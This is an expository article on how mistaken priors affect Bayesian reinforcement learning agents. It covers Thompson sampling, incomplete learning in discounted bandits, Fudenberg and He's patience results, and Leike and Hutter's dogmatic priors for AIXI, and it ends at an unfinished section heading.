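# Wrong priors in Bayesian reinforcement learning: what they cost and what can be done

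## What does the prior do in a Bayesian learning agent, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Bayesian reinforcement learning methods let an agent choose actions one after another in an environment it does not fully know. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. After each action, it receives a reward and some information, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and uses the result to choose its next action. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives two main reasons for this approach: a designer can put existing knowledge into the prior, and a distribution over environments lets the agent calculate the value of exploration. Both advantages depend on the prior, so an agent with a wrong prior draws wrong conclusions from its data and misjudges which data are worth collecting.

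### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of K actions, or arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. It does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website choosing among banner ads. Each arm is an ad, a click is a reward of 1, and $\theta_k$ is the unknown probability that a visitor clicks ad $k$. The goal is to get as many clicks as possible over $T$ visitors, where $T$ is called the horizon. The site can exploit its existing data by showing the ad with the best record, or explore by showing a little-tested ad, which will probably get fewer clicks now but may turn out to be better.

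An action in a bandit changes only what the agent knows, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) it also changes the agent's situation. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an online shop, for example, the state includes the contents of the customer's cart, and each product suggestion may change them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the process has no fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the total reward finite by giving a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The discount factor matters a good deal when the agent decides whether to experiment, because it sets how much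 the later benefits count.

### From prior to posterior

Write $\theta$ for whatever the agent does not know about its environment. The prior is $p(\theta)$. The likelihood, $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observations if $\theta$ were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one, which gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

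For an arm that either succeeds or fails, the usual prior is the beta distribution, Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$, with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each success adds one to $\alpha$ and each failure adds one to $\beta$, so the starting values act like counts of imaginary successes and failures. Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible. If an agent with this prior tries an arm five times and gets two successes, its posterior is Beta(3,4), with mean 3/7, or about 0.43. A more sceptical agent starts from Beta(1,20), with a mean near 0.05. After the same five results, its posterior is Beta(3,23), with a mean of only 0.12, because its prior carries the weight of 21 observations.

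The same is true of Gaussian (bell-shaped) priors. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) gives the formula for rewards with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean, and a prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$ counts as much as $1/\sigma_0^2$ observations. Once the agent has more observations than that, the data get more weight than the prior.

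So more data can correct the sceptic's mistake. If the arm succeeds 70% of the time and the sceptic sees 700 successes in 1,000 tries, its estimate is 0.69, compared with 0.70 from the uniform prior. But the sceptic has little reason to try the arm that many times, and as long as it treats the arms as independent, its belief about an arm it does not pull does not change.

### Two ways of acting on a posterior

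The thorough way is to account for future learning when planning. Suppose an agent has two rounds, without discounting, and a choice of two arms. One gives a certain reward of 0.55, and the other gives 1 with unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Under the uniform prior the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that looks one step ahead takes the sure arm twice and collects 1.10. An agent that looks two steps ahead tries the unknown arm first. If the arm succeeds, which has probability one half, the agent's estimate rises to 2/3 and it stays with that arm; otherwise it switches to the sure arm. The expected total is $0.5 + \tfrac12(0.667) + \tfrac12(0.55) \approx 1.108$, slightly more than 1.10. Adding a single imaginary failure to the prior makes it Beta(1,2). Trying the unknown arm first is then worth only 0.88, so the agent takes the sure arm both times and its belief about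 the unknown arm never changes.

To do this calculation in any MDP, treat the agent's belief as part of the state. Let $b$ be the current distribution over environments, so that the enlarged state is the pair $(s,b)$. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it can average them over $b$, and Bayes' rule fixes its next belief once it sees the next state. An unknown problem has become a known, much larger one, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral dissertation, developed computational procedures for it. Its Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that may follow, is

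$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big].$$

In this equation, the value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is the highest that any action can achieve, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state and next belief $b'$. Because $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, an action's value includes the better decisions the agent can make later because of what it learned. The policy that solves this equation is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward when the average is weighted by the prior.

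Computing the Bayes-optimal plan exactly is rarely feasible. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that with $S$ states, there can be $S^t$ combinations of state and belief to consider after $t$ steps. Discounted bandits with independent arms are an exception, because the agent can compute a separate score for each arm (the Gittins index) and pull the arm with the highest score. For most other problems, researchers use approximations. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, simulate many possible futures, each in an environment drawn from the current belief, and prove that with enough simulations the plan converges to the Bayes-optimal one. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, hold the belief fixed while planning and add a reward for visiting uncertain parts of the environment. Guez and colleagues call the exact solution optimal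 "with respect to [the agent's] beliefs", so more computing power removes planning errors but does not correct errors in the prior.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids the planning problem. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if it were the true one, updates the posterior, and draws again. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with three arms. The agent has tried two of them 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Under uniform priors, Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are the posterior probabilities that each is the best. An agent that always took the arm with the highest estimate would stay with the first and probably never return to the third. But how much Thompson sampling explores depends largely on the prior. With the sceptical Beta(1,20)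 prior on the third arm and the same data, the probability of trying that arm falls from 0.18 to roughly one in ten million.

### Average loss and loss in one environment

Regret is the reward an agent gives up by not always taking the best action. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, define two versions for bandits. Frequentist regret fixes one environment $\theta$ and averages only over chance events and the agent's own randomness:

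$$R_T(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \max_i \mu_i(\theta) - \mu_{I_t}(\theta) \big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu_i(\theta)$ is the mean reward of arm $i$, and $I_t$ is the arm the agent pulls in round $t$. Bayesian regret then averages this over the prior: $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,R_T(\theta,\pi)$. The choice of measure is separate from the choice of algorithm, so one can ask for the frequentist regret of a thoroughly Bayesian agent.

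The two can differ greatly. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm succeeds 40% of the time in environment A and 90% of the time in environment B, and B has a prior probability of one in 10,000.

| Policy | Regret in A (prior 0.9999) | Regret in B (prior 0.0001) | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the risky arm | 0 | 400 | 0.04 |
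| Test it for 50 rounds, then keep the better arm | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Never trying the risky arm gives the lowest possible Bayesian regret, 0.04, because even one try adds 0.1 to the regret in the almost certain environment A. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries it, and in B it collects 500 instead of a possible 900. Liu and Li note that the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability. For B, this bound is 0.04 divided by 0.0001, or 400, which is exactly the agent's regret there. A small Bayesian regret is a weak guarantee for any environment that the prior treats as very unlikely.

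### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

People may mean two things by a wrong prior. Sometimes environments come from a stable source, as when a company has run hundreds of similar ads, and the prior is wrong if it differs from the actual distribution of click rates. In other cases there is only one environment and no distribution to match, so the prior is wrong to the extent that it leads the agent away from what is true of that environment. In both cases it helps to check the support first, which is the set of environments the prior does not rule out.

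A prior has **wrong weights** when its support includes the truth but it gives the truth too little probability. The effect depends heavily on whether the prior overestimates or underestimates the arms. Russo and colleagues drew the success rates of three arms from Beta(1,50), Beta(1,100) and Beta(1,200), so all three were usually poor, and ran Thompson sampling both with those priors and with uniform ones. Over 10,000 simulations the uniform priors raised regret and slowed learning. But because a uniform prior greatly overestimates such arms, the agent tries them and soon learns that they are poor. An agent whose prior is too pessimistic about an arm may never try it, and so never correct the error. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a case with safe arms that give a reward half the time and risky arms that give one either a quarter or three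 quarters of the time. The agent's prior gives the good version of a risky arm probability $1/T^2$, so the chance that Thompson sampling tries any risky arm within $T$ rounds is only of order $1/T$. When a risky arm is in fact good, the agent loses a quarter of a reward in nearly every round.

**Wrong links between actions.** A prior can also link actions, so that results from one change the estimate for another. *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2015) reports simulations with actions laid out in space, where neighbours give similar rewards. Adding that correlation to an otherwise poor prior recovered much of the performance of a well-informed one. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) limits this benefit to cases where the assumed correlation is correct. That condition is becoming more important as designers draw correlations from new sources.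 In *Structure, Not Belief* (2026), a language model estimates the correlations, and the bound on Bayesian regret does not apply when the estimate is wrong.

Suppose the unknown means of two arms each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a third arm is known to give a reward of exactly 0. The agent assumes a correlation of 0.99 between the first two means. It tests the first arm thoroughly and learns that its mean is −1. Its estimate for the second arm drops to −0.99, with a standard deviation of only 0.14, although it has never pulled that arm. The probability that Thompson sampling prefers the second arm to the third falls from one half to about one in a trillion. If the arms are unrelated and the second is excellent, the agent will almost certainly never find out. The truth is still in the prior's support, so this too is an error in the prior's weights, but here the agent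 started out undecided about the second arm and accurate data about a different arm made it wrongly certain.

**The prior's support can exclude the truth.** If the prior gives the true model zero probability, no amount of data can correct it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call a set of models misspecified if no model in it matches the true distribution of rewards for every action. The definition covers every action because a model can fit the action the agent keeps taking and be badly wrong about the others. For example, a prior excludes the truth if it assumes that click rates never change when in fact they drift. In such cases the posterior can settle on a false model or never settle.

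This is ruled out if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability. A continuous prior, such as the uniform one, gives every single value probability zero, so the usual requirement there is positive probability for every neighbourhood of the truth. A grain of truth can be hard to secure. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace the condition to Kalai and Lehrer's work on repeated games, where the environment includes other players who also plan using their own beliefs. Each player's prior must cover strategies that are optimal given everyone else's priors, and for a long time game theorists could achieve this only for small classes of strategies.

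### Why experience may not correct the error

In ordinary statistics, the data don't depend on what the statistician believes. A bad prior makes early estimates less accurate, but enough data will usually correct it as long as the truth is in the prior's support. A Bayesian learning agent, however, chooses actions based on its beliefs, and those actions affect which data it collects. A mistaken belief about an action can therefore keep the agent from ever collecting the evidence against that belief. Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm that charges high prices and so observes demand only at high prices.

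*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares two idealised systems whose priors cover every computable possibility. The first only predicts a sequence, and changing the universal computer that defines its prior changes its number of errors by at most a constant. The second, AIXI, chooses actions to maximise reward, and no comparable result holds for it. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and the bias of its prior is "retained indefinitely".

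Shortsightedness can produce the same trap without any error in the prior. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) considers a series of agents who each choose whichever of two arms currently looks better. Even if the arms' true means are drawn from the agents' prior, the probability that no agent ever tries the arm with the lower prior mean is at least the gap between the two prior means. Planning ahead gives an agent a reason to experiment, but the agent calculates the value of an experiment from its prior, which may be wrong. So even a Bayes-optimal agent can permanently stop trying the best arm.

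## Can a Bayes-optimal agent settle on a worse action forever?

In the two-round choice between a safe arm and an unknown one, a slightly more pessimistic prior was enough to stop the agent from experimenting. The same happens if the safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Under the uniform prior, trying the unknown arm first has an expected total reward of about 1.083, compared with 1 for playing safe twice. Under Beta(1,3), which has a mean of 0.25, trying the unknown arm first is worth only 0.75, so the agent plays safe twice and learns nothing about the unknown arm.

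A longer horizon doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent acts forever with discount factor $\gamma$. If it prefers the safe arm today, it will have the same belief and face the same decision tomorrow, so it will choose the safe arm forever. Under Beta(1,3), testing the other arm once lowers expected reward in that round by 0.25. At best, the test would reveal the arm's true success rate from the next round on, and the agent would use the arm only if that rate were above 0.5. Averaged over the prior, this knowledge would add 1/64 to expected reward per round. Later rounds have a combined weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so a test cannot make up for the lost reward unless that weight is at least 16, which requires $\gamma$ to be at least 16/17, or about 0.94. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries the arm, even if the arm would succeed every time.

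An agent with a uniform prior can end up in the same position through bad luck, because two failures turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(1,3). At $\gamma = 0.9$, this agent starts with the unknown arm but abandons it for good if the first two pulls fail. If the true success rate is 0.7, that happens at least 9% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gives up after four straight failures at the latest, which happens with probability 0.8%. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the figures are seven failures and 0.02%. Other unlucky sequences add to these probabilities. The agent makes no planning error in any of these cases, because under its beliefs another test would lower its expected return.

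### Incomplete learning in discounted bandits

Economists call this incomplete learning, and they first studied it in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. The seller does not know how demand depends on price, and learns about a price only by charging it. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild found that with a finite set of prices and discounted profits, a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually.

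The result extends beyond pricing. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, considered any finite or countably infinite number of independent arms, each with one of finitely many possible reward distributions, or types. They proved that whenever an optimal strategy selects an arm, that arm has at least one type under which it has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. While the agent keeps choosing that arm, it learns nothing about the others, one of which may be better. Banks and Sundaram also showed that good types are more likely than bad ones to remain optimal forever if higher rewards are always stronger evidence of a better type, but that this can fail otherwise. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, generalised both this result and the pricing result, and traced the incomplete learning to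 discounting.

With separate arms, the agent can experiment only by giving up a whole round on the arm it prefers. A seller who can charge any price could experiment more gently, by changing the price a little. McLennan showed in 1984 that even then the optimal seller may never learn the truth. Learning can stop at a price where the competing theories of demand predict the same probability of a sale. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale or a refusal at that price is no evidence for either. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, the average demand is $1 - 0.5p$, and the price with the highest expected revenue is 1. A seller who thinks only about the next customer will charge that price forever, losing 8% of the possible revenue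 if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is.

A seller can drift to that belief without starting there. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) explain how in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*. As the seller's price approaches the uninformative one, each sale reveals less and beliefs move more slowly, so a step towards that belief is harder to undo than a step away from it. They give conditions under which an agent can still get stuck this way when it cares somewhat about the future. If it cares enough, however, actions close to the uninformative one are generally suboptimal, and the optimal policy jumps from one side of that action to the other.

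*Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (Kelly, 1981) studies the limit as $\gamma$ approaches one, for arms that succeed or fail, with independent success rates drawn from a common prior. The optimal policy tends to a rule that pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. As long as every arm fails sometimes, this rule avoids incomplete learning because it never abandons an arm. The current arm eventually has more failures than another, and the agent switches. But this also means that the agent never settles on the best arm. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the two arms collect failures equally fast only if the better one gets 62.5% of the pulls, so the worse one keeps getting the other 37.5%. At any fixed discount factor below one, the agent follows the rule only approximately and may still stop experimenting too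 early.

Whether incomplete learning is a defect depends on the objective. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, distinguishes a tradition that prioritizes finding the better arm from two others that balance this goal against rewards, with the balance determined by the horizon or the discount factor. A discounting agent that stops experimenting has struck the best balance under its prior. But if that prior is wrong, the agent may believe the risk of settling on the worse action is tiny when it is actually a certainty.

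### When patience is enough

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, ask when a patient agent can avoid large losses whatever the truth is. It was already known that, in standard bandits, the Bayes-optimal agent's average reward approaches that of a fully informed agent as patience grows, provided one averages over the prior. Because such an average can hide large losses in unlikely environments, Fudenberg and He fix the true environment $\theta$ and measure discounted regret there:

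$$R_\gamma(\theta,\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\max_i \mu_i(\theta) - \mu_{I_t}(\theta)\big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into a loss per round, so that one can compare agents with different patience.

Their condition on the prior uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution from two possible outcomes to any finite number. Let $D(\theta)$ be the density obtained by giving every arm its own independent Dirichlet prior. The agent's actual prior must have the form

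$$p(\theta) = f(\theta)\,D(\theta), \qquad 0 < c_- \le f(\theta) \le c_+ < \infty.$$

The condition requires the prior to match a product of independent Dirichlet priors up to a factor that stays between two positive constants. Every independent beta prior qualifies, including the sceptical Beta(1,3). Some priors that correlate the arms also qualify, such as the density $1 + \rho(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$ for two arms with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, for any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1. Priors that put positive probability on a single point or exclude a whole region of possible environments do not qualify.

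Under this condition, Fudenberg and He prove that

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\ \sup_\theta\ \sup_{\pi\ \text{optimal}} R_\gamma(\theta,\pi) = 0.$$

The first supremum takes the worst possible truth for each $\gamma$, and the second takes the worst optimal policy if several are tied. This is compatible with Rothschild's result. At any $\gamma$ below one, the agent may still settle on a worse arm, but the average loss from doing so approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches one. The agent may also settle on an arm only slightly worse than the best, so its regret can be very small even if it never learns which arm is best.

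The proof, which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 generated in conversations with the two economists, begins with a crude plan in which the agent pulls every arm $m$ times and then stays with the one that has the best average. The agent loses at most a constant times $m$ in the first stage. Afterwards, the expected loss from picking the wrong arm is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ per round, over an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. If $m$ is about $H^{2/3}$, the total loss is of order $H^{2/3}$, a fraction of $H$ that shrinks as $H$ grows. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as this plan when losses are averaged over the agent's current beliefs.

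Fudenberg and He use the condition on the prior to get from that average to one fixed truth. The condition ensures that, with high probability, the posterior always keeps at least some fixed share of its weight close to the truth. An arm that is clearly bad in the true environment is also bad in the environments close to it. So if the agent kept pulling such an arm, its expected loss under its posterior would be substantial, which contradicts the first step's result that an optimal agent's expected loss is small.

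One gap remains because the agent's predicted probabilities for observations differ from the true ones. Fudenberg and He close it by dividing the agent's lifetime into stretches of at most $H$ rounds, ending a stretch early if the count of any outcome roughly doubles. Within each stretch, the predicted and true probabilities stay close enough for the bound to carry over from one to the other.

This result is only partly reassuring, because the theorem fixes the prior first and then assumes as much patience as that prior requires, which may be a great deal. For an agent with the Beta(1,20) prior and a safe arm with a reward of 0.5, the calculation at the start of this section shows that even one test cannot be worthwhile unless the effective horizon is at least about 20 million rounds. A website with fewer visitors than that would never show the ad, even if everyone who saw it would click.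 For any given level of patience, there is a beta prior sceptical enough to stop the agent from experimenting at all.

A patient agent can also lose early on. Fudenberg and He let someone else judge the agent's losses with a different discount factor, provided that person's horizon is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's. To show why this condition is needed, they describe a buyer with a uniform prior over a product's quality. If patient enough, this buyer will keep paying 0.5 for a worthless product through any given number of failures, because they still see some chance that it is good. A seller who cares only about those early sales can profit greatly from such a buyer.

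### A prior that no amount of patience overcomes

The condition on the prior cannot be weakened to full support, which requires only that every neighbourhood of every possible environment has positive prior probability. Fudenberg and He show this with a bandit that has two arms, A and B, where each pull gives a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent's prior has an atom, which is a single point with positive probability. It puts probability 9/10 on the environment in which A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0. It spreads the remaining 1/10 over all possible pairs of reward distributions, using independent uniform priors for the two arms, so it has full support. In the true environment, A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 1.

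At every discount factor between 0 and 1, every Bayes-optimal policy chooses A forever and loses half a unit of reward per round. This follows from comparing two plans. Under the first, the agent tests B immediately and then continues in any way it likes. Under the second, it pulls A until A pays something other than 1/2, and only then carries out the first plan. A reward of 0 or 1 from A would prove the atom false, so under the second plan the agent waits for proof before taking the risk.

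A always gives a reward of 1/2. If the atom is true, B gives 0, so testing B now earns the agent 1/2 less than waiting. The atom has weight 9/10, so the second plan gains an expected advantage of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ from this case.

If the atom is false, waiting delays whatever the agent might have gained from B. Suppose each pull of A gives a reward other than 1/2 with probability $r$. The wait then averages $1/r$ pulls, and the agent loses at most 1, the largest possible reward, on each pull. The wait is long when $r$ is very small, but the uniform prior gives such values so little weight that the overall average is only two pulls. The atom is false with probability 0.1, so the expected loss from waiting is at most $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

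Waiting is better by at least 0.25 even before discounting, which further reduces the loss from waiting. Patience makes no difference because both sides of the comparison cover a limited number of rounds. A patient agent cares more about the rewards that B might bring in the distant future, but it expects to get nearly all of them even if it waits, because it plans to test B soon.

Each further reward of 1/2 makes waiting more attractive. After $n$ of them, the bound on the expected loss from waiting falls from 0.2 to $0.2/(n+1)$ on the same scale, while the advantage stays at 0.45. The atom predicted all of these rewards and most of the alternatives did not, so its posterior probability is about 99.8% after ten pulls. In the true environment, the surprise the agent is waiting for never comes, so the agent grows increasingly certain that B is worthless without ever pulling it. The dogmatic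 prior can trap AIXI in a similar way, by putting most of its weight on an environment that punishes every departure from one policy.

Full support doesn't help because it concerns only what the agent could learn if it had the data. After any finite history, the posterior still gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and a few pulls of B would rule the atom out, but the agent never makes those pulls. This failure depends on the link between the arms. If they were independent under the prior, A's rewards would give no information about B, so the agent would have no reason to delay trying B until it had seen more of them.

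The true environment in this example is a single point with prior probability zero, but the agent also does badly in nearby environments, which together have positive probability. Suppose A pays something other than 1/2 once in 1,000 pulls on average, while B still nearly always pays 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has an effective horizon of 100 rounds but waits 1,000 on average before leaving A, so about 91% of the discounted weight falls on rounds spent with A. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the share drops to about 9%. Patience helps in this environment, but for any $\gamma < 1$ there are others, closer to the original, where most of the discounted weight still falls on rounds spent with A.

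Fudenberg and He use a game to show that removing atoms from the prior is not enough in general either. Each of two players can take a safe payoff of 2/5 or a risky one that depends on what a third player does. Both risky options are worth 1/2, but each of the first two players starts out pessimistic about their own. If either took the risk, both would see what the third player does. So each waits for the other to take it, and neither ever does, however patient or long-lived they are. Meanwhile, they see another of the third player's moves in every match, and because their priors link the two moves, this makes them more pessimistic. The first player's estimate of the risky payoff falls towards 1/15. These priors have continuous densities that are positive everywhere inside the range of possibilities, but the links between moves are too strong for the condition to hold. The example also refutes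 a claim that Fudenberg and He published with Daniel Clark in 2022.

### When the truth depends on the agents' patience

In many economic settings, people learn about something that depends partly on what other learners do. In an example from Fudenberg and He, commuters choose between two routes every day. Route B always has a delay of 1/2. Route A has a delay of 1 with probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and no delay otherwise. New commuters all have a Beta(3,1) prior, with mean 3/4, on the probability of a delay on A, and they see only the delays on the route they take.

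If $\gamma$ is below 1/3, nobody ever tries A, because the first trip alone would bring an expected loss of $\tfrac34(1-\gamma)$ per round, more than the 1/2 they lose by always taking B. Route A therefore stays empty and has no delays. The commuters' pessimism about it is completely wrong, but they never find out because they never take it.

The threshold of 1/3 comes from a deliberately simple bound, and the trap extends to higher values of $\gamma$. A commuter's chance of avoiding a delay on A follows Beta(1,3), and B is as good as a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5, so this is the same decision as in the worked example. Commuters therefore avoid A at least up to a $\gamma$ of 0.94. Fudenberg and He also show that trying A is worthwhile at least when $\gamma$ is above about 0.995, by evaluating a plan that takes A three times and continues only if all three trips are free of delays.

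As commuters become more patient and live longer, the share on A approaches one half. The probability of a delay there rises from 0 to 1/2, although neither the road nor the prior has changed. Because this probability changes with patience, a guarantee for each fixed truth would be of little use here, which is why Fudenberg and He wanted a bound that covers all possible truths at once. However, learning the truth doesn't make the commuters better off as a group. Their average delay is 1/2 whether nobody uses A or half of them do, but it would be 7/16 if only a quarter did. A toll of 1/4 on route A would bring the share of patient commuters using it to one quarter.

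Fudenberg and He leave open how far one can relax their condition. They do not know whether losses still vanish for every truth in an ordinary bandit if the prior has a full-support density that links the arms more strongly than they allow, or if the priors are independent but their density falls towards zero at the extremes faster than any Dirichlet density. It is also an open question how patient an agent must be before its losses become small. Finite-time regret bounds exist for the Gittins strategy when rewards are Gaussian, but their theorem gives no sharp estimate of the patience required.

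## How badly can an agent with a universal prior behave?

For some universal priors, the Bayes-optimal policy is about as bad as a policy can be. A universal prior gives positive weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it contains a grain of truth if the true environment is computable. A designer who knows nothing about the environment might choose such a prior to avoid a wrong one by ruling out as little as possible. But the prior still has to divide its weight among infinitely many environments, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it does so.

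### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's programs, given a suitable translator. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used universal machines to define a prior over sequences of bits. Suppose the machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a program of 10 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one of 20 bits. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with it. Sequences that short programs can produce therefore get high probabilities. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$.

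Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) extends this idea from prediction to action. An environment is now a program that reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Each environment $\nu$ gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, for example $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and the weighted average of the environments is the universal mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$. (Strictly, the mixture also includes some environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior. No computer can run it exactly, so researchers use it as a theoretical model of a very capable agent.

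### What a different machine costs a predictor

The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. By the invariance theorem, however, a string's shortest descriptions on two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant, however long the string is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python. An interpreter for either language can be written in the other, so a program in one also runs in the other once the interpreter is added.

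A similar result holds for predictors. Suppose a program generates a sequence of bits, and a predictor with Solomonoff's prior always guesses the likelier next bit. When it guesses wrong, it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability it assigns to the sequence so far. That probability can never fall below $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, so the predictor makes at most $K$ errors. If $K$ is 500 on one machine and a translator to another machine takes 100 bits, the bound on errors rises to 600, even for a sequence of a billion bits.

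The constant can still matter. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that two universal priors need not make the same predictions, and that the ratio between the probabilities they assign to any given sequence can be anything. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that only approximates the ideal one, trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The predictor's average-case guarantee keeps the same form, but the term for its approximation error can grow by a factor of $4^c$, where $c$ is the largest difference in complexity between the machines. At $c = 10$, this factor is about a million.

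AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never get evidence about the actions it avoids, and a mistaken belief about one of them can reduce its reward in every round.

### An environment that punishes disobedience

Leike and Hutter show how large this loss can be by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always do nothing". They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0, and it continues to do so forever. The new mixture is

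$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights in a universal prior may sum to less than one, so this is a legitimate mixture. It is also still universal, because every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ has positive weight in $\xi'$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the punishing environment has a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture a weight of 0.005.

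Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen the history $h$. Both parts of the mixture gave this history the same probability, so $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of the punishing environment is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.990.$$

This weight on the punishment stays the same however long the agent obeys, whereas in Fudenberg and He's example with an atom, experience made the agent more certain of its mistake.

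Let $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ be the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ after history $h$, according to $\xi$ and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it deviates, the punishing environment contributes nothing. The original mixture contributes at most 1, the highest possible value, with a weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating is therefore worth at most

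$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099.$$

So AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is above 0.01, and can deviate only when it expects almost no reward from $\pi$. If $\pi$ brings a reward of 0.02 per round and $\xi$ predicts this correctly, AIXI continues to follow $\pi$, even if another action would bring 1. A single deviation would be enough to correct the error, because any reward above 0 afterwards would prove $\nu$ false.

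More patience does not help, because a patient agent cares more about what it might gain by deviating but also more about an eternity without reward. The comparison therefore holds for every discount factor. Leike and Hutter describe a game in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit, such a prior can make AIXI keep pulling any one arm with a positive expected reward. The construction also works for other Bayesian agents if their priors can put enough weight on a suitable punishing environment.

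The same change of prior would hardly affect a predictor. The original mixture keeps a weight of 1/200, and $\log_2 200$ is about 7.6, so the bound on the number of errors rises by less than eight.

### Every computable policy is nearly optimal under some universal prior

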